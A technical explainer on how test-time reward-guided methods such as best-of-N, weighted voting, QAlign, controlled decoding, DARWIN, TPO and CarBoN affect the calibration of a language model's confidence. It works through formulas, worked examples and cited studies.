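# Effect of test-time reward-guided optimisation on language model calibration and confidence

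## Confidence, calibration and reward models

Test-time reward-guided optimisation is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing its weights. This model, called the base model, generates several candidate answers to a prompt. A second model, the reward model, gives each one a score meant to reflect its quality or correctness. A search procedure picks high-scoring candidates or steers generation toward them. The best-known procedure, best-of-N, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

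A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. People can then use its confidence to decide which answers to check and which to act on. Reward-guided optimisation changes which answer the model gives, so it can change both the chance that the answer is right and the confidence attached to it. The two need not change together, and whether they do depends partly on which of several measures of confidence one uses.

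### Responses as draws from a distribution

Given a prompt $x$, a language model defines a probability distribution over every possible response $y$. It builds the probability of a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A model generates a response by sampling from this distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered "2" or "3" each time, but the correct answer is 1.

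The probability describes how often the model would produce a piece of text, and nothing in the definition ties it to how often the text is true. Many responses can also reach the same final answer by different wording or reasoning. The probability of a final answer $a$ is therefore a sum over all the responses that end in it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ ending in } a} p(y \mid x)$$

### How a reward model is trained

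Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the usual construction, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for the whole response. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability of preference:

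$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the annotators' actual choice. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both responses have the same score, the preference probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

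A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a raw score of 3 has no fixed meaning, and scores for different prompts need not share a scale. Annotators may also prefer a response for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct.

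Where answers can be checked, developers can train on correctness directly. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school maths problems, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" to output the probability that a solution is correct. The standard loss for this kind of training is binary cross-entropy, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and $s$ is the model's output after a sigmoid:

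$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[z \log s + (1-z)\log(1-s)\big]$$

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when $s$ equals the true probability that $z=1$. Training therefore pushes the output toward a calibrated probability, at least for solutions like those in the training set. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a small verifier the same way, using 16 answers per training question, sampled as they would be when the verifier is in use. Cobbe and colleagues noted that a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still be labelled correct.

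A process reward model scores partial solutions step by step. Researchers often interpret its score as the chance that the solution will eventually succeed. This interpretation fits best when the training targets came from completing the solution from each step and checking the results. If annotators only marked whether each step was valid, the score instead estimates the step's validity.

### Four kinds of confidence

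Suppose we sample ten responses to the DEEPSEEK question from a base model that reasons before it answers. Seven end in "2" and three in "3", and the system returns one of the seven. The system could report at least four different numbers as the confidence for that answer. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of confidence | Source of the number | Value for "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | The probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens | 0.99 |
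| Stated confidence | A number the base model writes in its response | 0.90 |
| Agreement confidence | The share of sampled responses with the same final answer | 0.70 |
| Score confidence | A probability of correctness read off the reward model's score | 0.15 |

The token probability is so high because of the text before the answer. Once the reasoning has counted two Ds, "2" is almost the only plausible continuation. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports this effect in a model trained to reason. The model usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, which inflated the probability of the answer tokens that followed. Length is a separate problem, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every token. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_t\big)$ for an answer of $m$ tokens.

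Even for a fixed answer, this number depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models on four question sets constant and varied only the preceding text. The geometric mean averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. It was usually below the models' accuracy after the bare question, which makes the answers look underconfident, and always above it after the original prompt, which makes them look overconfident.

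Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is text that the base model generates like any other, and it changes with the phrasing of the request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording the request, with its meaning and the answers unchanged, moved stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true.

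Agreement confidence estimates the sum $p(a \mid x)$ defined above. As the number of samples grows, the share of them ending in $a$ approaches the probability that the base model gives to $a$ by any route. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used ten samples in this way because many commercial models did not reveal their token probabilities. There is also a weighted version, in which each response counts in proportion to a weight such as its reward score:

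$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Agreement among a base model's answers doesn't indicate correctness when the model repeats the same mistake. DeepSeek-V3's ten answers about DEEPSEEK were all "2" or "3", both wrong, so the more common answer had at least 50% agreement. On 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that answers were unanimous in four of one model's nine errors and two of another model's eight.

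Score confidence comes from a reward model separate from the base model. A reward model trained on correctness labels outputs it directly, but scores from one trained on preferences have no fixed zero, so researchers must first fit a curve from scores to observed accuracy on answers whose correctness is known. Optimisation affects score confidence more directly than other confidence measures because procedures such as best-of-N select answers for their high scores.

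### Measuring calibration

Let answer $i$ have confidence $c_i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration, in the form given by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, requires that

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated bins fall on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above. The diagrams in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) show that overconfidence was common among the models, which stated 88% confidence on average. Their stated confidence was still informative, because accuracy rose strongly with it.

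Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, weighted by the number of answers in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and like cross-entropy it is a proper scoring rule:

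$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

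A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three in each group are right. The reliability diagram has two points, (0.6, 0.6) on the diagonal and (0.9, 0.6) well below it. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 0.9 bin and 0 in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

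For the Brier score, the 0.9 group contributes 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 and the 0.6 group contributes 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. The total of 2.85 over ten answers gives 0.285. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 6 pairs, lower confidence in 6, and the same confidence in 12. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 6)/24 = 0.5.

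ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports a signed gap, defined as mean confidence minus accuracy. Here the gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, which indicates overconfidence.

The same ten answers, with the same six right, could carry other confidences:

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five and 0.6 for five, three right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
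| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for the six right answers, 0.85 for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.291 | 1 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. With scores of 0.95 and 0.85, a cut-off at 0.9 would catch every error, but anyone who read 0.85 as an 85% chance of being correct would be badly misled. *CALIBER* (2026) separates these properties as absolute calibration and failure prediction, which is also commonly called discrimination. The Brier score depends on both, so it barely differs between the top and bottom rows even though their ECE and AUROC are far apart.

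Discrimination and calibration also diverge in real systems. On a multi-step question set, Damani and colleagues found that token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A similarly accurate model trained with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.69 but a much lower ECE of 0.03.

The best kind of confidence also varies between studies. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.586 for stated confidence, 0.780 for token probability and 0.821 for agreement, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the trivia set TriviaQA. Meyer and colleagues tested other models on 100 TriviaQA questions and found that stated confidence scored much higher than agreement (0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790). However, they used only three extra samples per question, which makes agreement a coarse measure,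 and each model made only eight or nine errors, so the estimates are imprecise. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that which kind of confidence looked best depended on the evaluation measure.

### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE is the most widely reported of these measures and the easiest to misread, because a constant forecast can bring it close to zero. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier that was right 85% of the time and replaced all its confidences with its average accuracy on separate data. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the standard corrections they tried. The Brier score, computed over all the classes, rose from 0.227 to 0.275 because the replacement discarded information about which images were hard. They recommend always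 reporting a proper scoring rule alongside ECE.

Binning can also distort ECE. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the answers in a wide bin have confidence 0.35 and half have 0.65, while the accuracy is 0.5. The errors cancel and the bin contributes nothing to ECE, although every confidence is off by 0.15. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer answers, which adds noise. The noise inflates ECE by an amount that depends on accuracy, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the choice of bins can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. However, binning often matters less than the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang switched between ECE estimators, the difference between stated and token-probability confidence changed by 0.005 to 0.027 on average, whereas changing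 the text before the answer changed it by 0.287.

The dependence on accuracy matters more for reward-guided optimisation, whose purpose is to raise accuracy. If every answer has the same confidence $q$ and a share $a$ of the answers is right, then, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out,

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

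Suppose a base model is right half the time and its stated confidence is always 90%. Its ECE is 0.40 and its Brier score is 0.41. If selection raises accuracy to 70% and the stated confidence stays at 90%, ECE drops to 0.20 and the Brier score to 0.25, even though the confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the stated confidence had always been 50%, the same gain in accuracy would have raised ECE from 0 to 0.20.

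A similar pattern appears in Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition maths problems. Accuracy was 62.8%, 21.7% and 18.8%, and ECE was 0.338, 0.753 and 0.789. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.97 for each set, as they would if the model's stated confidence averaged roughly 97% however hard the problems were.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing two systems only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, or reweighting the answers until the accuracies match. With these controls, the system that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse. Comparisons of ECE before and after a selection step should also control for accuracy.

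### Other meanings of "calibration"

Some work on reward models uses the word for something else. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the "calibrated reward" of a response as its win rate, by reward score, against responses $z$ drawn from a reference model $\pi$:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,z)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) = r(x,z)\}\Big]$$

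This puts the scores for every prompt on a common scale from 0 to 1 and removes the arbitrary offset that preference training leaves behind. The result is a rank, although it looks like a probability of being right. If the reference model can produce only wrong responses to a question, the highest-scoring one still gets a calibrated reward close to 1.

Other papers use "calibration" to mean adjusting a model's logits, the raw scores from which its token probabilities are computed, to remove a bias toward certain answers. The aim is usually higher accuracy, and the adjusted probabilities may not match the chance of being right any better than the original ones did.

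## How answers are optimised toward a reward without gradients

Gradient-free methods use the reward model only to score text, and use those scores to choose, weight or revise answers. They don't calculate gradients, which measure how the reward would respond to a small change in the text or in a model weight. Many of them therefore work even with a commercial language model that returns only text.

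### Best-of-N and soft best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses independently from the base model, scores each one with a reward model and returns the top scorer, so it can only return a response that the base model has produced. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the base model gives a good response with probability $\sigma$, the chance that N draws include at least one is $1-(1-\sigma)^N$. For $\sigma = 0.01$, this is 15% with 16 draws and 47% with 64. The reward model must then also rank the good response first.

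The only way to adjust the strength of best-of-N is to change N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second control, β. The method draws and scores N candidates in the same way, but then picks one of them at random, with probability

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(r(x,y_j)/\beta)}$$

As β approaches 0, the top candidate's probability approaches 1 and the method becomes best-of-N. When β is very large, every candidate is about equally likely and the result is an ordinary sample from the base model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, obtain the same formula by maximising expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. Their β is the reciprocal of the one here, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.

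Suppose a base model gives five answers to the DEEPSEEK question, with invented reward scores. Three end in "2" and score 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25, one ends in "3" and scores 0.10, and one ends in "1", the correct answer, and scores 0.60. Best-of-5 returns "1". Soft best-of-5 returns "1" with probability 0.88 if β is 0.1, and 0.26 if β is 1.

As N grows, the output of soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution, which reweights every response the base model could give:

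$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)}$$

This distribution maximises expected reward minus a penalty for differing from the base model. The penalty is β times the distribution's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the method's output shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of candidates. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ when $\beta \ge 1/\ln(1+4N\varepsilon)$, so stronger optimisation (smaller β) needs more candidates to keep the same guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee holds for β ≥ 0.50 with 16 candidates and β ≥ 0.27 with 100.

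Best-of-N has no fixed target of this kind, because raising N always pushes its answers further toward high scores. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that under strong assumptions, including a bell-shaped distribution of rewards, best-of-N resembles sampling from a tilted distribution whose β falls as N rises. If the rewards form a single bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the paper's formula gives a β of about 0.73$s$ for 10 samples, 0.42$s$ for 100 and 0.32$s$ for 1,000.

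### Reward-weighted voting

Plain majority voting groups the samples by final answer and returns the most common one. The weighted version, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) sets it out, adds up scores instead of counting heads:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score each one.
2. For each distinct final answer $a$, add the scores of the responses that end in it: $V(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r(x,y_i)$.
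3. Return the answer with the largest total.

Dividing each total by the sum of all the scores gives a weighted agreement confidence. Some versions use $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the weight in place of the raw score. The choice of weight matters a great deal, as the five invented answers show:

| Weight of each response | Share for "2" | Share for "1" | Share for "3" | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
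| 1 (plain vote) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | "2" |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 | "2" |
| exp(score/β), β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 | "2" |
| exp(score/β), β = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 | "1" |

The same five responses give 20% or 88% confidence in "1", depending on a constant the developer chooses. Each share in the last two rows is also the probability that soft best-of-5 would return that answer.

Raw scores are reasonable weights when they are probabilities of correctness, but a poor choice when they come from preference training and have no fixed zero. In that case, adding 10 to all five scores would make the weighted vote close to an unweighted one. Exponential weights avoid this problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any answer's share of the vote.

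Faria and Smith point out that voting with exponential weights is a form of importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. As N grows, an answer's share of the weighted vote approaches its probability under the tilted distribution. But if the base model rarely produces high-reward responses, the estimate depends on only a few samples.

Weighting votes is useful even with very few samples, because a plain vote cannot settle a disagreement between two responses. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* tested a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With two samples per problem, weighted voting was right 72.7% of the time and plain voting 70.0%, compared with 71.0% for a single answer generated by choosing the most probable token at each step.

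*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that in the worst case both kinds of voting fall short of the best answer by a fixed amount, however large N becomes, even with an exact reward function. This happens because the result also depends on how often the base model gives each answer. Even when votes are weighted by score, a right answer with a score of 1 and 5% of the samples loses to a wrong one with a score of 0.1 and 60% of the samples.

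### QAlign

QAlign, Faria and Smith's own method, samples from the tilted distribution by repeatedly rewriting the end of one response. It starts from an ordinary base-model response $y$ and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a position in the current response uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending, which gives a new response $y'$.
3. Accept $y'$ with the probability below; otherwise keep $y$ for another step.

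$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of $y$ in tokens. QAlign always accepts a new response that has the same length and a higher reward. If the new response's reward is 0.1 lower and β = 0.1, QAlign accepts it 37% of the time when it is the same length and 74% of the time when it is half as long.

The procedure is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. The general rule compares the target probabilities of $y'$ and $y$, then corrects for how likely the procedure is to propose each one from the other. In QAlign, the base model's probability for the new ending appears in both the target and the proposal, so it cancels. The length ratio remains because each position in a response of $|y|$ tokens has a $1/|y|$ chance of being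 the starting point. QAlign can therefore use any model that can continue a given text, even if its token probabilities are unavailable.

For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over the chain of responses. For open-ended requests, it returns the response whose wording overlaps most, on average, with the others. The share of responses in the chain that give a particular answer is a form of agreement confidence. As the chain gets longer, this share approaches the answer's probability under the tilted distribution rather than under the base model. Successive responses also share their opening text, so 100 steps carry less information than 100 independent samples.

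In QAlign, a longer Markov chain better approximates a target distribution that β has already fixed. Faria and Smith designed it this way to avoid the over-optimisation that best-of-N risks as N grows.

### Guided decoding and tree search

A search procedure can also use reward before a response is complete. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains a "prefix scorer" $V$ to predict the average reward the base model would earn if it continued from a partial response. Training the scorer uses gradients, as training any reward model does, but it happens beforehand and leaves the base model frozen. The scorer can be used in two ways at inference.

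The token-level version reweights the base model's choices at every step:

$$p_V(z \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(z \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\big(V(x, y_{<t}, z)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose two tokens have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and predicted rewards of 0.2 and 0.5. With β = 0.3, the second token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64. This version needs the base model's token probabilities and changes its decoding, so each text has one probability under the base model and another under the steered model.

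The block-level version uses ordinary sampling:

1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the base model.
2. Keep the continuation with the highest value of $V$ and discard the rest.
3. Repeat from the end of the kept text until the response is complete.

Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. Their method can also show the user text after M tokens, whereas best-of-N must finish every response before showing any.

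Beam search keeps several partial responses at each stage instead of one. In mathematics, the scorer is often a process reward model and each block is a reasoning step. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) describes a variant called particle filtering, which converts the step scores into probabilities and uses them to sample which partial solutions to continue, much as soft best-of-N does with complete ones. Most such searches generate the same number of candidates for every block, but *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the number.

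DARWIN, an evolutionary search, changes the prompt as well. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Darwin*, apply the reward model directly to unfinished answers, without a separate prefix scorer. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start an archive that contains the user's instruction.
2. Pick an instruction from the archive and have the base model write several variants of it, by rephrasing it or adding detail.
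3. Generate the next $m$ tokens of an answer to each variant. The main experiments used $m = 40$.
4. Score every partial answer against the user's original instruction. Keep the top $k$ and replace each of the others with a copy of one of them, chosen at random.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answers are complete.
6. Add to the archive the variants that most often led to top-$k$ answers, if they did better than the instruction they came from, and begin another cycle.

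The method selects the answer with the highest reward. Scoring against the original instruction matters because a variant may change the request. For example, if the base model turns a request for a story about cats into one about dogs, the resulting story should score poorly.

Hung and colleagues ran DARWIN with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Three search cycles raised the win rate from 25.3% to 33.9%, while best-of-15, which generates a similar number of answers, reached 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, best-of-15 scored slightly higher than the three-cycle search (8.67 against 8.40). Both benchmarks rate open-ended answers, so the results do not show whether the answers were more often correct. Rewriting the instruction also tended to make the answers longer, which makes win rates harder to compare.

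### Revision from written critiques

Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) gives the base model a reason to write something different. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe this loop:

1. Sample N responses, score them and store them with their scores.
2. Take the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in the store.
3. Ask the base model to explain the strengths of the first and the weaknesses of the second.
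4. Ask it to turn this critique into instructions for improvement.
5. Have it write N new responses that follow the instructions, then score and store them.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds and return the highest-scoring response in the store.

Li and colleagues call the critique a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training, although TPO computes no numerical gradient. In one of their examples, a user asked for good universities for robotics. The best response scored −0.3 and the worst −6.5. According to the critique, the best response listed five universities, while the worst named only one.

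The reward model supplies only the two scores, so the base model has to infer the reasons for the difference and may get them wrong. Li and colleagues found that TPO depends on the base model's ability to interpret the scores and act on them. Two rounds were enough for one capable model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama without preference training, to outscore the preference-trained version on nearly all their benchmarks.

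The critique and instructions become part of the prompt for the next round. The base model therefore generates the new responses from this longer prompt, and it may assign their tokens quite different probabilities when given only the user's question.

### CarBoN and the limits of "gradient-free"

CarBoN, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, uses the first half of its samples to adjust how the base model generates the second half:

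1. Generate N/2 responses to the problem and score them with a process reward model.
2. Take the top-scoring quarter of these responses.
3. Fit a shift vector $\delta$ and a temperature $T$ that make this quarter more probable.
4. Generate another N/2 responses with the adjusted model.
5. Select the final answer from all N, by highest score or by weighted vote.

The adjusted distribution for the next token is

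$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\,\delta, T) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell_t + W\delta}{T}\right)$$

where $\ell_t$ holds the base model's logits and $W$ is its fixed output layer. The product $W\delta$ adds the same amount to a given token's logit at every position, so a token that is common in the high-scoring responses can become more likely throughout. The temperature makes the distribution sharper when it is low and flatter when it is high.

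To fit $\delta$ and $T$, Tang and colleagues minimise the negative log-probability of the selected responses $\mathcal{D}$, plus a penalty on large shifts:

$$\min_{\delta,\,T>0}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x;\,\delta, T)\big] + \lambda\|\delta\|^2$$

CarBoN runs this fit with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for 100 passes over the stored logits of each problem. It is therefore not gradient-free, even though the base model's weights stay frozen. Its gradients don't pass through the reward model, whose scores only decide which responses enter the fit, so the method is a borderline case. It needs access to the base model's logits and output layer.

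Fully gradient-based methods differentiate the reward itself. Yuan and colleagues' SEA moves a continuous version of the response along the reward gradient. GGRO, which Lin and Zhang (2026) present in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, uses that gradient to choose tokens and inserts them where the base model is uncertain.

On MATH-500, CarBoN with 64 samples matched or beat ordinary weighted voting with 256 samples for all four models in the main comparison. CarBoN's adjustment, which Tang and colleagues call "calibration", raises the probability of high-scoring responses whether or not they are correct.

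The fitted temperature may partly offset this, because it rose steadily with problem difficulty. If a token's logit is 2 points above that of the only alternative, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 lowers its probability from 92% to 84%. Flatter distributions on harder problems would bring token probabilities closer to calibration, but the study measured only accuracy, not whether the probabilities matched it.

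### Which kinds of confidence can change

If the weights are frozen and decoding is unaltered, the base model assigns a given text the same probability before and after optimisation. The reported token-probability confidence can still change because the system may return a different text.

The probability that the whole system returns an answer can differ from the share of samples that give it. Given the five DEEPSEEK candidates, best-of-5 returns "1" with certainty, although only one of the five gives that answer. That certainty comes from the selection rule and is not evidence that "1" is correct.

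Stated confidence depends on when the base model writes it. If each candidate includes its own confidence, selecting a candidate doesn't change that number. If the system asks for confidence after selection, the selected answer is in the prompt, and the base model may state more or less confidence than it would for an ordinary sample. It has no information about how many candidates were rejected unless the prompt includes it. With TPO, a critique left in the prompt could also affect the stated confidence, since it explains why one response is better than another.

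Confidence estimated from agreement between samples depends on which samples the system counts. Independent samples from the base model give the same estimate as they would without search, but many search procedures produce samples that are not independent. DARWIN replaces its other partial answers with copies of the best ones, so its final candidates may agree only because they share an opening.

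Score confidence is fixed for a given text and reward model. Every method that returns the highest-scoring candidate still raises the reported score, because that candidate scores at least as high as any other.

In the table, "selection only" means that the measure stays the same and the reported value can change only because the system returns a different answer. The other entries give another way the reported value can change.

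| Method | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence | Agreement confidence | Score confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N and soft best-of-N | Selection only | Selection, or a new request with the answer in view | Selection only | Selection only; best-of-N always takes the top score |
| Reward-weighted voting | Selection only | Selection, or a new request | Reward weights change the shares | Selection only |
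| QAlign | Selection only | Selection, or a new request | Shares approach tilted probabilities | Selection only |
| Controlled Decoding, token level | Differs if read from the steered distribution | Steering can alter the number as the model writes it | Samples come from the steered distribution | Selection only |
| Controlled Decoding, block level | Selection only | Selection, or a new request | Samples come from the guided search | Selection only |
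| DARWIN | Differs if read after a rewritten instruction | Rewritten instruction can affect it | Candidates share copied openings | Selection only; takes the top score |
| TPO | Differs if read after the critique and instructions | Critique and instructions can affect it | Revisions follow shared instructions | Selection only; takes the top score |
| CarBoN | Differs if read from the adjusted logits | Adjusted logits can alter the number as the model writes it | Half the samples come from the adjusted model | Selection only |

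## What theory predicts for the probability of an answer

Voting with exponential weights and QAlign's chain of responses both estimate an answer's probability under the tilted distribution. A system could report that probability as its confidence. Its calibration would depend on how far the reward moves the base model's probabilities and how informative the reward is about which answer is right.

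### How a reward shifts the odds

For two responses to the same prompt, dividing one tilted probability by the other cancels the normalising sum:

$$\frac{p_\beta(y_1 \mid x)}{p_\beta(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1 \mid x)}{p_\beta(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

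The log-odds of one response against another therefore shift by their reward difference divided by β. If $y_1$ scores 0.3 higher and β is 0.1, the log-odds shift by 3 and the odds in favour of $y_1$ grow by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. With β = 0.3, the factor is 2.7. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same whatever the value of β.

When many responses end in the same answer, the answer's probability grows in proportion to the average of their exponential weights:

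$$\frac{p_\beta(a \mid x)}{p_\beta(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{answer } a\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{answer } b\big]}$$

The largest values dominate an average of exponentials, so the average depends on the spread of an answer's rewards as well as their mean. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average is $\exp(\mu/\beta + s^2/2\beta^2)$, which Faria and Smith derive for clusters of responses.

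Suppose responses with the right answer have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while those with a wrong answer have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.09. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.65, because responses with the wrong answer are more likely to have very high scores. The tilt favours the right answer when β is above 0.15 and the wrong answer when β is below it, even though the reward scores stay the same.

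### When the tilted probability is calibrated

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by the strength of new evidence. Suppose exactly one candidate answer is right, and let $e$ stand for the evidence in the reward model's scores. Then

$$\frac{P(a \text{ right} \mid e)}{P(b \text{ right} \mid e)} = \frac{P(a \text{ right})}{P(b \text{ right})}\cdot\frac{P(e \mid a \text{ right})}{P(e \mid b \text{ right})}$$

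Comparing this with the tilt gives two conditions that together guarantee calibration:

1. The base probabilities are calibrated.
2. For each answer, reward divided by β equals $\log P(e \mid a \text{ right})$, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to the question.

The reward model must also add evidence that the base probabilities do not already reflect. Otherwise, multiplying the two counts the same judgement twice. Errors in the base probabilities and in the reward can cancel, but the method does not ensure this.

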